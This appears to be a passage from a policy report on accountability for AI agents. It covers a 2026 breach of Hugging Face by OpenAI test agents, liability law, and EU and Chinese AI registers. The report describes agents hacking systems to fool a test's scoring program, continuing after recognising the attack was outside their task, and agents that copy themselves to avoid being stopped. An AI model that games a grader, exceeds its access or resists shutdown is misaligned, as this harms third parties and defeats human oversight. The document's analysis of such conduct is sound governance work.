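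Accounts differ on how much credit OpenAI deserves for finding the link. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity itself. Sources told Reuters that the company did not know about it until after Hugging Face had contained the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August chronology fits the second version better. OpenAI's monitoring did raise the alert of 19 July, but that was six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and the alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own network.

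Attribution thus depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to get in touch and say what it had found. Platformer points out that no rule required the company to publish so much detail. Attribution would probably have been possible without OpenAI's disclosure, however. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and investigators with the hostname could have sought OpenAI's records. This would have taken longer and worked only if OpenAI had kept the records.

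### Enquiries, subpoenas and an invited investigation

The most detailed outside findings so far come from Wijk and colleagues, researchers whom OpenAI invited in. They spent six days at the company over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for their analysis. OpenAI decided which dates they would examine and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

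Even on these terms, the investigation improved the public account. In July OpenAI had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. The researchers found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. But the agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the researchers did not judge how staff had handled the alerts.

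Regulators moved more slowly. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, told Reuters on 3 August that it was monitoring developments at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had just reported similar incidents with its own models. On 8 October the ICO announced that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) states that some of the reported cases involved agents that had reached external systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

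In October, the ICO was still enquiring into what had happened. A penalty would normally require a finding that a company had broken a particular rule, and Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that the ICO had found nobody in breach and had imposed no penalties. The same announcement listed ten developers that had changed their data practices or promised to. Those changes followed two years of ICO scrutiny of how developers handle personal data and were not a sanction for the summer's incidents.

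Also on 8 October, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which will inform guidance and a statutory code. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests across the call's six themes. In one, the ICO asks about logs that record an agent's identity next to each action and reveal any tampering. Such logs would have been useful in the case of OpenAI's altered transcripts. In another, it asks what developers should tell deployers so that each company knows its role under data protection law. The ICO concedes that policy alone cannot solve many of these problems.

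CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence that a company cannot simply ignore, but it does not mean that the company has broken the law. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

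Both regulators are using powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. The ICO can act where an agent has handled personal information, and the FTC where a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. An agent that damaged a firm's servers without handling personal information might fall outside the ICO's remit. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill introduced on the day of OpenAI's disclosure and discussed in a later section, deals with agents directly.

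### Existing oversight once the owner is known

One reading of the case is that the existing system worked as soon as the companies had identified the owner. OpenAI accepted responsibility within a day. On 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym runs, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model. To stop the agents, OpenAI had to deal with the model as well as the running processes, and on 29 July it still found and shut down one more version of a related model. All this happened without any outsider needing a register of agents, and the ICO and the FTC could start asking questions under existing law.

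This reading gets a good deal right, but the case was easy in some respects. OpenAI is a famous company with a known address, a reputation to protect and staff who could identify the agents as theirs. Hugging Face also had little wish for a fight. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions for its defence. If somebody had been running an open-weight model on a private machine, as Hugging Face suspected early on, that person would have had good reason to keep quiet.

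The official response has also consisted mostly of questions so far, though investigations often take longer than a few months and this one may yet lead to findings. For now, the case is better evidence that regulators can make a known company explain itself than that they can make it change what it does. The next section discusses who would have to pay for the damage.

### Tracing an agent and supervising it

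The opposite reading is that identification came too late. By the time the companies connected the breach to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets. On this view, agents should carry an identity that a victim can read during an attack, or at least a contact address for whoever is running them.

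Hugging Face expelled the agents without knowing whose they were, so knowing the owner would have made little difference to its defence. But it could not stop the tests that had produced them. These continued for another week, and on 19 July agents broke into further parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. If Hugging Face had known the owner, a telephone call to OpenAI on 13 July might have prevented those break-ins. However, an agent that uses stolen credentials is unlikely to display its own, so the identifying mark would have to come from the network or the computing provider.

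The bigger problem for this reading is that OpenAI could identify its agents before the breach began. On 27 June its staff traced the suspicious activity to a particular test and let it continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service, and two days later the tests resumed. Stopping the June run would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out came from later runs, and OpenAI had closed the earlier security hole by then. A longer pause after 5 July would at least have delayed the attack and given staff time to understand the message board, whose significance the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet learned. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

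Tracing an agent means working backwards from its actions to whoever is responsible for it. Investigators can do this over several days if the logs survive and the companies involved share them. Supervision has to happen while the agent is running. Somebody must see what it is doing, recognise that it has gone wrong, and have the power and a reason to stop it. Better credentials and tamper-evident logs mainly help with tracing, and they help with supervision only if a person or program examines the records in time to stop the agent.

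OpenAI offers some evidence that closer supervision was possible. After the incident, it ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on a set of the agents' records and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it already understood, so the result may overstate how well the system would have performed at the time. A flag also does not stop an agent by itself, as the alert of 27 June had already shown. OpenAI has since promised to monitor its agents' reasoning and centralise its response to incidents. These measures leave the decision to stop an agent with the company running it.

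## Liability law applied to agents without a register

Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in, and therefore whom it could ask to pay, without needing a register. On one view, the law should work this way for agents in general. People and companies already answer for what they do with their tools, so agents need neither a register nor a legal status of their own. A working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community partly supported this view in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, perhaps after some adaptation. They also expected claimants to have serious practical trouble proving what had gone wrong.

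### Agents as ordinary software

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026), who teach business law and computer science respectively at Georgia Tech, argue that the word "agent" has misled lawyers into treating software like a human representative who responds to rewards and penalties. In their view, agency law is more useful as a specification that lists the harms a principal needs protection from, so that engineers can build those protections into the product.

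The harms are familiar. In one of their examples, a business owner lets software handle sales, and it sells a product for half its value. They mention a real company where something similar happened. The owner honoured the prices the software had misquoted and kept testing it to prevent more errors. As in the Air Canada case, the customers knew whose business it was.

Desai and Riedl argue that much of the protection comes from application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests that one computer system will accept from another. For example, a pizza chain's server can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas, regardless of why the agent placed it. They also want developers to improve training by including the duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest that bind human agents, which current methods of aligning models with human values lack. They want agents to explain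 their actions in ways that help users prevent or reverse mistakes.

This works best where the agent has to go through a well-designed interface. OpenAI's Operator clicked and typed in a browser, and the servers it reached may have been built for human customers. The agents in the ExploitGym tests were looking for flaws in other people's systems, so limits on what those systems were supposed to accept did not stop them. When the engineering fails, the victim needs a legal ground for compensation.

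### Five grounds for making somebody pay

**Agency law** makes a principal answerable for what an agent does with actual or apparent authority. **Negligence** makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care towards someone they owe a duty of care. **Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. **Enterprise liability** makes a business pay for the losses typical of its activities, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrongs at work. **Strict liability** makes someone pay without any fault or defect, usually because they chose to do something especially dangerous. In an old English example, which IMDA also discusses, a landowner is liable if something hazardous they brought onto the land escapes and causes harm.

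Strictly speaking, AI agents do not fit the first of these. The lawyer Adrian McCullagh, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), notes that software cannot assent to act for anyone, as a legal agent must. That may matter little in practice. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if a government department gives a system credentials and presents it to citizens as acting for the department, a court would probably treat the system as the department's instrument and hold the department bound.

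Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* introduces a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, tests the same five doctrines against three kinds of deployment. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known. In the third, nobody can identify either. She concludes that all five doctrines fail in the third, at different points but for the same reason: there is no one to bear responsibility. The entries below follow from the general rules, and her own analysis may differ in detail.

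| Doctrine | One firm builds and deploys | Developer and deployer separate but known | Neither identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Binds the firm to orders within its actual or apparent authority | Binds the deployer, but may not reach the developer | There is no known principal to bind |
| Negligence | The claimant can look for carelessness within one firm | Each company can blame the other | Nobody can say whose conduct to judge |
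| Product liability | Weak if the firm used the agent itself and supplied it to no one | Can reach the developer if the claimant proves a defect | There is no known manufacturer to sue |
| Enterprise liability | Fits well if courts extend it to software | Courts must decide whose business created the risk | There is no known business |
| Strict liability | Avoids the dispute over care, if the law imposes it | The law must choose who pays | There is no one to collect from |

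### What Hugging Face could claim

The breach belongs in the first column because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* calls the company a clear target for a lawsuit. It is less clear that a lawsuit would succeed.

Victims of computer intrusion can sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the Act targets people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission, and it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. OpenAI did not intend the attack. Some of its agents continued after recognising that the attack lay outside their task, which would count heavily against a human intruder. *The Phantom Agent* proposes factors for deciding when courts should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional under a particular rule. Without some such step, the intention that the Act requires may be missing.

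Negligence looks more promising. Hugging Face could point to the two early alerts and OpenAI's decision to resume testing. OpenAI could answer that the attack came from later runs. It might also dispute whether this kind of loss is recoverable. Courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for negligence when a stranger has lost only money, and much of the cost of an intrusion is staff time.

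Product liability fits the case poorly because nothing OpenAI had sold harmed Hugging Face. Enterprise liability would fit much better. If 700 employees had broken into another company's servers while trying to do well in a work assignment, a court might well make the employer pay, even though nobody had told them to. But that rule covers employees, so a court would have to extend it to software.

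A lawsuit can also uncover information. In American litigation each side must hand over relevant documents, and a judge settles disputes about what is relevant. In a negligence claim these documents would include records of how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts, which the invited investigators did not examine. The public might still learn little, since companies often settle such claims confidentially.

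### When the user and the developer are different people

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. The loss was trivial, but the case shows why the second column of the table is harder. The man did not ask for a hack, and the developer presumably did not want one.

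In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that tort law is hard to apply here because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao distinguishes autonomous drift, pure tool use and collaborative planning. Ordinary rules on defects and warnings still cover pure tool use. For the other two, Yao draws on how the common law treats people who act together. The fitness class looks like drift, at least if the man had no reason to expect what the agent would do.

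Foreseeability may be a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Negligence generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Since July 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to break into a computer system to finish a task. Each well-publicised incident weakens this excuse for the next defendant. The excuse will remain available for some new kinds of harm. IMDA's group could not settle who should bear a loss when everyone has taken the relevant precautions and the agent still does something unexpected.

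Strict liability would avoid the argument about precautions, and Axios describes the choice between the two standards as a core dispute. The group in the IMDA paper applied both to a hypothetical agent that operates a computer, departs from its instructions and causes losses to third parties. Under negligence, the claimant had to identify the company at fault and show that its care fell below the standard and that the loss was not too remote. Strict liability spared end users and third parties much of that dispute, but the group worried that it could have no clear limit and encourage carelessness in people who knew someone else would pay.

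Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a difficulty that arises before anyone goes to court, which is working out what a user has authorised by telling an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million. The agent will have information about its activities that the user lacks. It has wide discretion, because the instruction does not say which platforms it may use or whether it may delegate to other agents. The user also cannot be sure that it is acting in the user's interests. Employers have the same three problems with people, and manage them with incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale that people cannot follow.

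Liability law may therefore make a deployer pay for conduct it had no realistic chance of noticing. A court might instead excuse the deployer for that reason and leave the victim with the loss.

One defense of existing law is that its incentives are meant for people. In a passage that Pearson quotes, Rajagopalan writes that AI can act intelligently but "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". A firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes can give it a smaller budget, require approval for large orders, or decide not to use it. Software is also easier to monitor than an employee in some respects, because a second program can read every action as it happens. This defense seems good for a company with engineers, but it is weaker for the small firm with the purchasing agent, which has to rely on whatever controls the provider supplies. Kolt still lists liability, along with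 inclusivity and visibility, as a principle that new legal and technical infrastructure should support.

### The developer behind the agent

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law overlooks the company that designed, built and marketed the agent. The agent purportedly acts for the user, but the company, which Lee calls a shadow principal, keeps a lasting and mostly hidden influence over what it does. In an example from The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a developer steers its shopping agent towards retailers that share revenue with the developer, without the user seeing this. If the small firm's purchasing agent had picked its supplier for that reason, the firm would still look like the only principal, and the supplier would bill the firm.

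*Agents Aren’t Agents* describes a similar problem with more parties. Developers, hosts and providers each control part of the agent, so it cannot give undivided loyalty to one user.

The best reply is that the law already has remedies for divided loyalty. Estate agents and brokers sometimes act for both sides, and the law usually allows it if they disclose the conflict and both clients agree. Consumer protection law can also deal with a company that hides a commission. Lee accepts part of this reply, because she wants to adapt the tools of agency law. Desai and Riedl would train the duty of loyalty into the model, but the company doing the training would also earn the commission, so someone outside it would have to check. A disclosure rule has a similar weakness when the bias lies in a model's training and leaves no payment or contract for a court to find.

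Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers. Existing legal doctrines give this some support. An injured stranger has no contract with the developer and usually cannot enforce one between the developer and the deployer. A developer sued for negligence can argue that it did not know how others would use the model. In product liability, a wrong action by a model that is usually right may not count as a defect, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

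Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), writes that under current rules a model developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its model's defects cause. Suppose a flaw will cause 10 million euros of harm across all the companies using the model, and the developer could fix it for 1 million. If the developer expects to pay for 5 per cent of the harm, the flaw will cost it 500,000 euros in damages, half the cost of the fix. Liability gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw only if the damages it expects to pay exceed the cost of the fix, which in this example requires a share above 10 per cent.

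The developer's share can rise, however, if a deployer that has compensated a victim recovers the money from the developer, either under their contract or under the rules that divide a loss between wrongdoers. A large bank can insist on a contract term that allows this before it buys, but a small firm generally has to accept the developer's standard conditions. IMDA expects parties with little bargaining power to end up with most of the risk if its allocation is left to the market.

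*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) considers whether developers and deployers should be liable in tort. According to The Regulatory Review, Herbosch favors targeted refinements to the law over a general overhaul. He thinks AI creates distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties. An article in Lawfare uses autonomous vehicles to illustrate the second problem. Developing them now may prevent accidents years later, but today's buyers will not pay for that benefit, so heavy early liability could stop a developer from producing something society would want. The argument is reasonable for vehicles that replace more dangerous drivers, but it is harder to apply to a purchasing agent, where most of the benefit goes to the firm that saves on staff.

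### California, the European Union and a draft in Congress

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) considers it an important principle that humans cannot disclaim responsibility by pointing to an AI's autonomy.

The Act does not create a new right to sue, so the claimant must still establish negligence or some other ground. It also lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company barred from arguing that "the AI did it" can therefore still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the AI did, which could have much the same effect in a negligence case.

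Srinivasan finds another gap where agents from several developers combine without a person directly authorising the combination. Suppose one company's travel agent engages another company's booking agent, which uses a third company's payment agent, and a traveller loses 9,000 dollars. A court finds the three developers equally at fault, but one is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the traveller gets 6,000 dollars. Under joint and several liability, the traveller can collect the full 9,000 from either solvent company, which then bears the risk of not recovering the bankrupt company's share. Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. These rules work only if the traveller can find out who made the agents. Srinivasan therefore asks for identity standards that connect agents to developers, because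 the developers could not be identified from even perfect logs of the agents' actions.

The European Union has chosen product liability, and its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the damage it causes, even without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component may also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside somebody else's agent. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

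These rules answer several of the objections about developers, but the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. A person might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs. The small firm with the 5,000-euro order would not, because it is a company and has lost only money. Hugging Face would have no claim either, because it is also a company and OpenAI had not put the research model on the market. Nor would the directive cover the loss in IMDA's example of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards.

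Victims in these cases have to rely on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). The debate has since revived. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. Jahangir notes that recent incidents have drawn attention to harm during testing, before a product reaches the market.

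The White House wants to rely heavily on lawsuits, without new rules, to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that go rogue. This doubt is a problem for the White House's approach, since lawsuits can discipline developers only if the law gives victims a claim.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The attack on Hugging Face closely fits that description. The text is a discussion draft that its sponsors can still change, and it has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Much would depend on whether a developer that had taken reasonable care would still have to pay, and on whether the rule would cover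 the developer of an open-weight model that someone else had altered.

### Agents whose owners cannot be found

Neither a stricter standard nor a new claim against developers completely fills the third column of the table. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold to account. Some people release such agents on purpose, and platforms already offer agents that keep no logs, hold cryptocurrency and copy themselves when somebody tries to stop them. An owner may also die, disappear or live in a country whose courts will not help. Sometimes the model's original developer is known but has little to do with the harm, because others have retrained the model or merged it with another.

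Existing law offers more help here than the table implies. American courts allow a claimant to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records from companies that may know who the defendant is. English courts can order a third party that has become involved in the wrongdoing to disclose similar information. A cloud company usually has its customers' payment details, so if an agent runs on a rented server, these procedures may produce the name that a register would have held.

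The method is slow, though, and legal fees could easily exceed a loss of 5,000 euros. It fails if the agent runs on private hardware or the provider kept no useful records. A compulsory register would have trouble with many of the same agents. Pearson concedes that registration would mainly catch agents that were already mostly law-abiding, but thinks it could still make operating unregistered agents more expensive if computing providers and other businesses refused to serve them. Rajagopalan's alternative, which a later section examines, also begins with registration. It has six layers, the last of which is a power of suspension.

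The named defendant may also be unable to pay. An agent can belong to a registered shell company with 10,000 euros in the bank. If the agent causes a million euros of damage, the victims can recover at most 10,000 from the company. Pearson cites the economist Steven Shavell, who called this the judgment-proof problem: liability deters someone only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. The company's owners therefore have little financial reason to spend more than 10,000 euros on preventing the damage, unless a court would hold them personally liable.

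## The EU and Chinese registers of AI systems

The European Union and China already have compulsory registers of AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to enter certain systems in a database, and China requires them to file algorithms and generative AI services with its internet regulator. Unlike ERC-8004, both registers have a legal entity behind each entry and an authority that can act against that entity. But each entry covers a product, such as an office assistant with 10,000 customers, rather than the individual agents those customers run.

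### The EU database

The AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents. Whether a provider must register an agent depends on the agent's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which systems can count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under Article 49, the provider of a high-risk system in these areas must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. Public authorities that use an Annex III system must also register, and may not use one that they find is missing from the database. Private companies that use one have no such duties.

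Annex VIII lists what the provider enters: its name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of the system's data and operating logic, whether the system is still on the market, and in which countries. The provider also uploads the declaration that the system complies with the Act and, in most cases, the instructions for use. Anyone can read these entries, except those for law enforcement, migration and border control, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

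Article 6(3) exempts an AI system in an Annex III area from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. A provider that claims the exemption must still register. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty, but the final amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept it and shortened the form. The provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system, but it must still state which condition it relies on and write down its full assessment. A trade union could therefore see that a company calls its recruitment tool a narrow procedural aid, but not why. A national authority could learn the reasons by requesting the assessment, if something prompted it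 to ask.

The same regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules six days before most of them were due to apply. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Annex III providers probably need not register before December 2027 either. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 49 is in Section 5, so its date of 2 August 2026 formally did not change. But the provisions that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, so they were postponed.

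Some agents may remain exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt until the design changes significantly. Providers update agents so often that few agents are likely to keep the exemption for long, although providers may dispute whether a newer underlying model counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

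The amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code describes the kind of technology an assessor is competent to examine and does not create a duty to register agents.

A provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system from the market or recall it.

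### China's filings

China began by regulating algorithms. Rules in force since March 2022 cover software that recommends videos, ranks search results or makes dispatching decisions. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of China's AI regulations by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), providers must file an algorithm and assess its security if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Roughly, this means it could influence what large numbers of people think or do. Since January 2023, a similar filing duty has applied to software that generates text, voices, images or virtual characters. For this software, both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer the service must file.

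The provider of a recommendation algorithm files within ten working days of launch. It gives its name, the type of algorithm and the field of use, and attaches a self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then has 30 working days to check that the papers are complete and issue a number, which the provider must display. The procedure is stricter for generative AI, where measures in force since August 2023 require public services with the same kind of influence to undergo a security assessment as well as file. In practice, companies wait for clearance before they launch, so the filing works much like a licence. A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has filed goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, with a local CAC office.

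The reviewers focus largely on what a model says. Hadfield cites a 2024 security standard that requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a question bank "correctly". A model could pass such a test and still, as an agent, order ten times as many goods as its principal wanted.

A provider that does not file can expect a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, the CAC can suspend the service. Fines under the algorithm rules run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a large platform, so suspension is the more serious threat.

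The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and that local offices had registered another 105 applications that year. The totals must be higher now, but more recent figures are partial. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that seven generative AI services running on phones completed the filing in July 2026. The same month, the CAC announced that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. This suggests the regulator acts on a large scale, but the figure covers violations in general and does not show how many of the products should have been filed.

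### China's 2026 documents on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued policy guidelines on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, reporting, and supervision by platforms and industry bodies.

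The guidelines also propose to "explore" platforms for registering agents, which would provide digital identities and information on each agent's developer, deployment and any compliance certificates. Such platforms would be closer to a register of agents than anything in the AI Act, but they are only a plan, and the proposal mentions the agent's developer without mentioning its principal.

Technical standards followed on 26 June. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that they have seven parts, including one on identity codes, and that state television described the aim as a unified identity framework for all agents. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, the standards are meant to address weak traceability and identity management, among other problems, but they are "guiding technical documents",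 which companies do not have to follow. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that in November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent promised in a self-regulatory pact to build verification and trust mechanisms for agents.

### One agent with two jobs

Suppose a company with 30 employees uses a general-purpose office agent, which the provider built on its own model. In the morning the agent books flights and hotels for the sales team. In the afternoon it reads 200 job applications and recommends ten people for interview.

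If the company is in the EU and the date is after 2 December 2027, the agent's travel booking in the morning requires no entry in the database, because Annex III does not cover it. The afternoon's work does require one, because Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Who has to register depends on what the provider has said the agent is for.

If the provider advertises the agent for recruitment, the provider registers it once for all its customers. The provider could hardly claim the Article 6(3) exemption, because ranking people by their suitability for a job is a form of profiling. It might be able to claim the exemption if the agent only copied dates and qualifications from the applications into a spreadsheet.

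If the provider sells the agent for general office work and the company uses it for recruitment, the company may count as the provider of a new high-risk system under Article 25. It would then have to register, write the technical documentation and assess whether the system complies. The original provider would normally have to help, but the amended article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could leave a 30-person company with duties it has little chance of meeting. Many such companies would probably not realise that a single instruction to an office assistant had made them providers.

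If the company and the provider are in China, and the provider offers the agent to the public, the provider will already have filed the underlying model. Neither the flights nor the job applications would change that filing, because it concerns the service and its influence on public opinion. The company has nothing to file if it only uses the agent internally. The May guidelines could lead to stricter treatment of recruitment if regulators decide it is a sensitive field, but their passage on risk levels does not mention recruitment.

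The table shows what an outsider could learn from the public part of each register about the agent's work that day.

| Information | EU database | Chinese filing lists |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, if the system is registered | Yes |
| Product or model | Yes, if the system is registered | Yes |
| Organisation using the agent | Only if it is a public authority | No |
| Particular running agent | No | No |
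| Limits set by the principal | No | No |
| What the agent did | No | No |

### Is it enough to supervise providers?

Critics can point to the last four rows. The responsible company named in the official registers is the product's supplier, which may have had no part in what a customer told the agent to do. Blycha and colleagues instead propose checking each act against a recorded authority, which a later section examines.

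The argument for supervising providers is that a dangerous fault in a model affects every agent built on it, and the provider can correct it everywhere at once. Similarly, when a car's brakes are defective, the authority deals with the manufacturer and does not need to know where each driver went. A register of every running agent would also be enormous. If each of the 10,000 customers started 20 agents a day, the register would gain 73 million entries a year from this product alone, and most would be out of date within hours.

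Events in China give this reply some support. On 15 July 2026, the day new rules on humanlike AI services took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were due to shut down their personalised agents. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that some users objected because they had come to rely on the agents for companionship. The two companies could withdraw the feature from all their users without any official having a list of the individual agents. The case is not a clean test, though, because an analyst quoted by Ma and Zhang thought the companies also wanted to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects, and because agents valued for companionship pose different problems from agents that sign contracts.

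The EU has also strengthened its supervision of providers. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the office agent in the example. It can demand access to the system and explanations of how it works, order the provider to keep data, inspect premises, and impose daily penalties until the provider complies. The researchers OpenAI invited to investigate the Hugging Face breach had no such powers. Authorities can also go to court without a register. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face breach, claiming the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

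Supervising the provider is less effective when the harm comes from how one customer used the agent. The AI Office's exclusive powers do not cover the 30-person company, which a national authority still supervises. If that authority suspects the provider is at fault, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The AI Office's strongest measure, withdrawing the product, would also stop the agents of the other 9,999 customers.

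A register could list each customer's deployment, a unit between a product and a running process. The office agent would then have 10,000 entries, each naming the company responsible for that deployment. Physical machines are easier to count than software, which is easily copied. A platform launched in Beijing in June can assign each humanoid robot its own identity from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). A register of software deployments would depend on providers reporting their customers accurately. Hadfield proposes a second register, alongside her public one for agents, in which developers of the most advanced models would confidentially disclose their training data, tests and known risks to the government so that it could anticipate new developments.

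How much a register of deployments would add depends on whether the victim already knows whom to contact. A rejected job applicant knows which company to complain to, and the AI Act requires companies to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A hotel with a mistaken booking has the guest's name. But suppose the agent, looking for a cheaper fare, breaks into an airline's reservation system, much as the Australian man's agent allegedly did to the fitness class. The airline would not know whose agent it was. If the provider had sold the agent only for office work, the airline would find no entry in the EU database. The provider might not have good records either, since the Act's detailed logging duties apply only to high-risk systems.

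## Estonia's agent code

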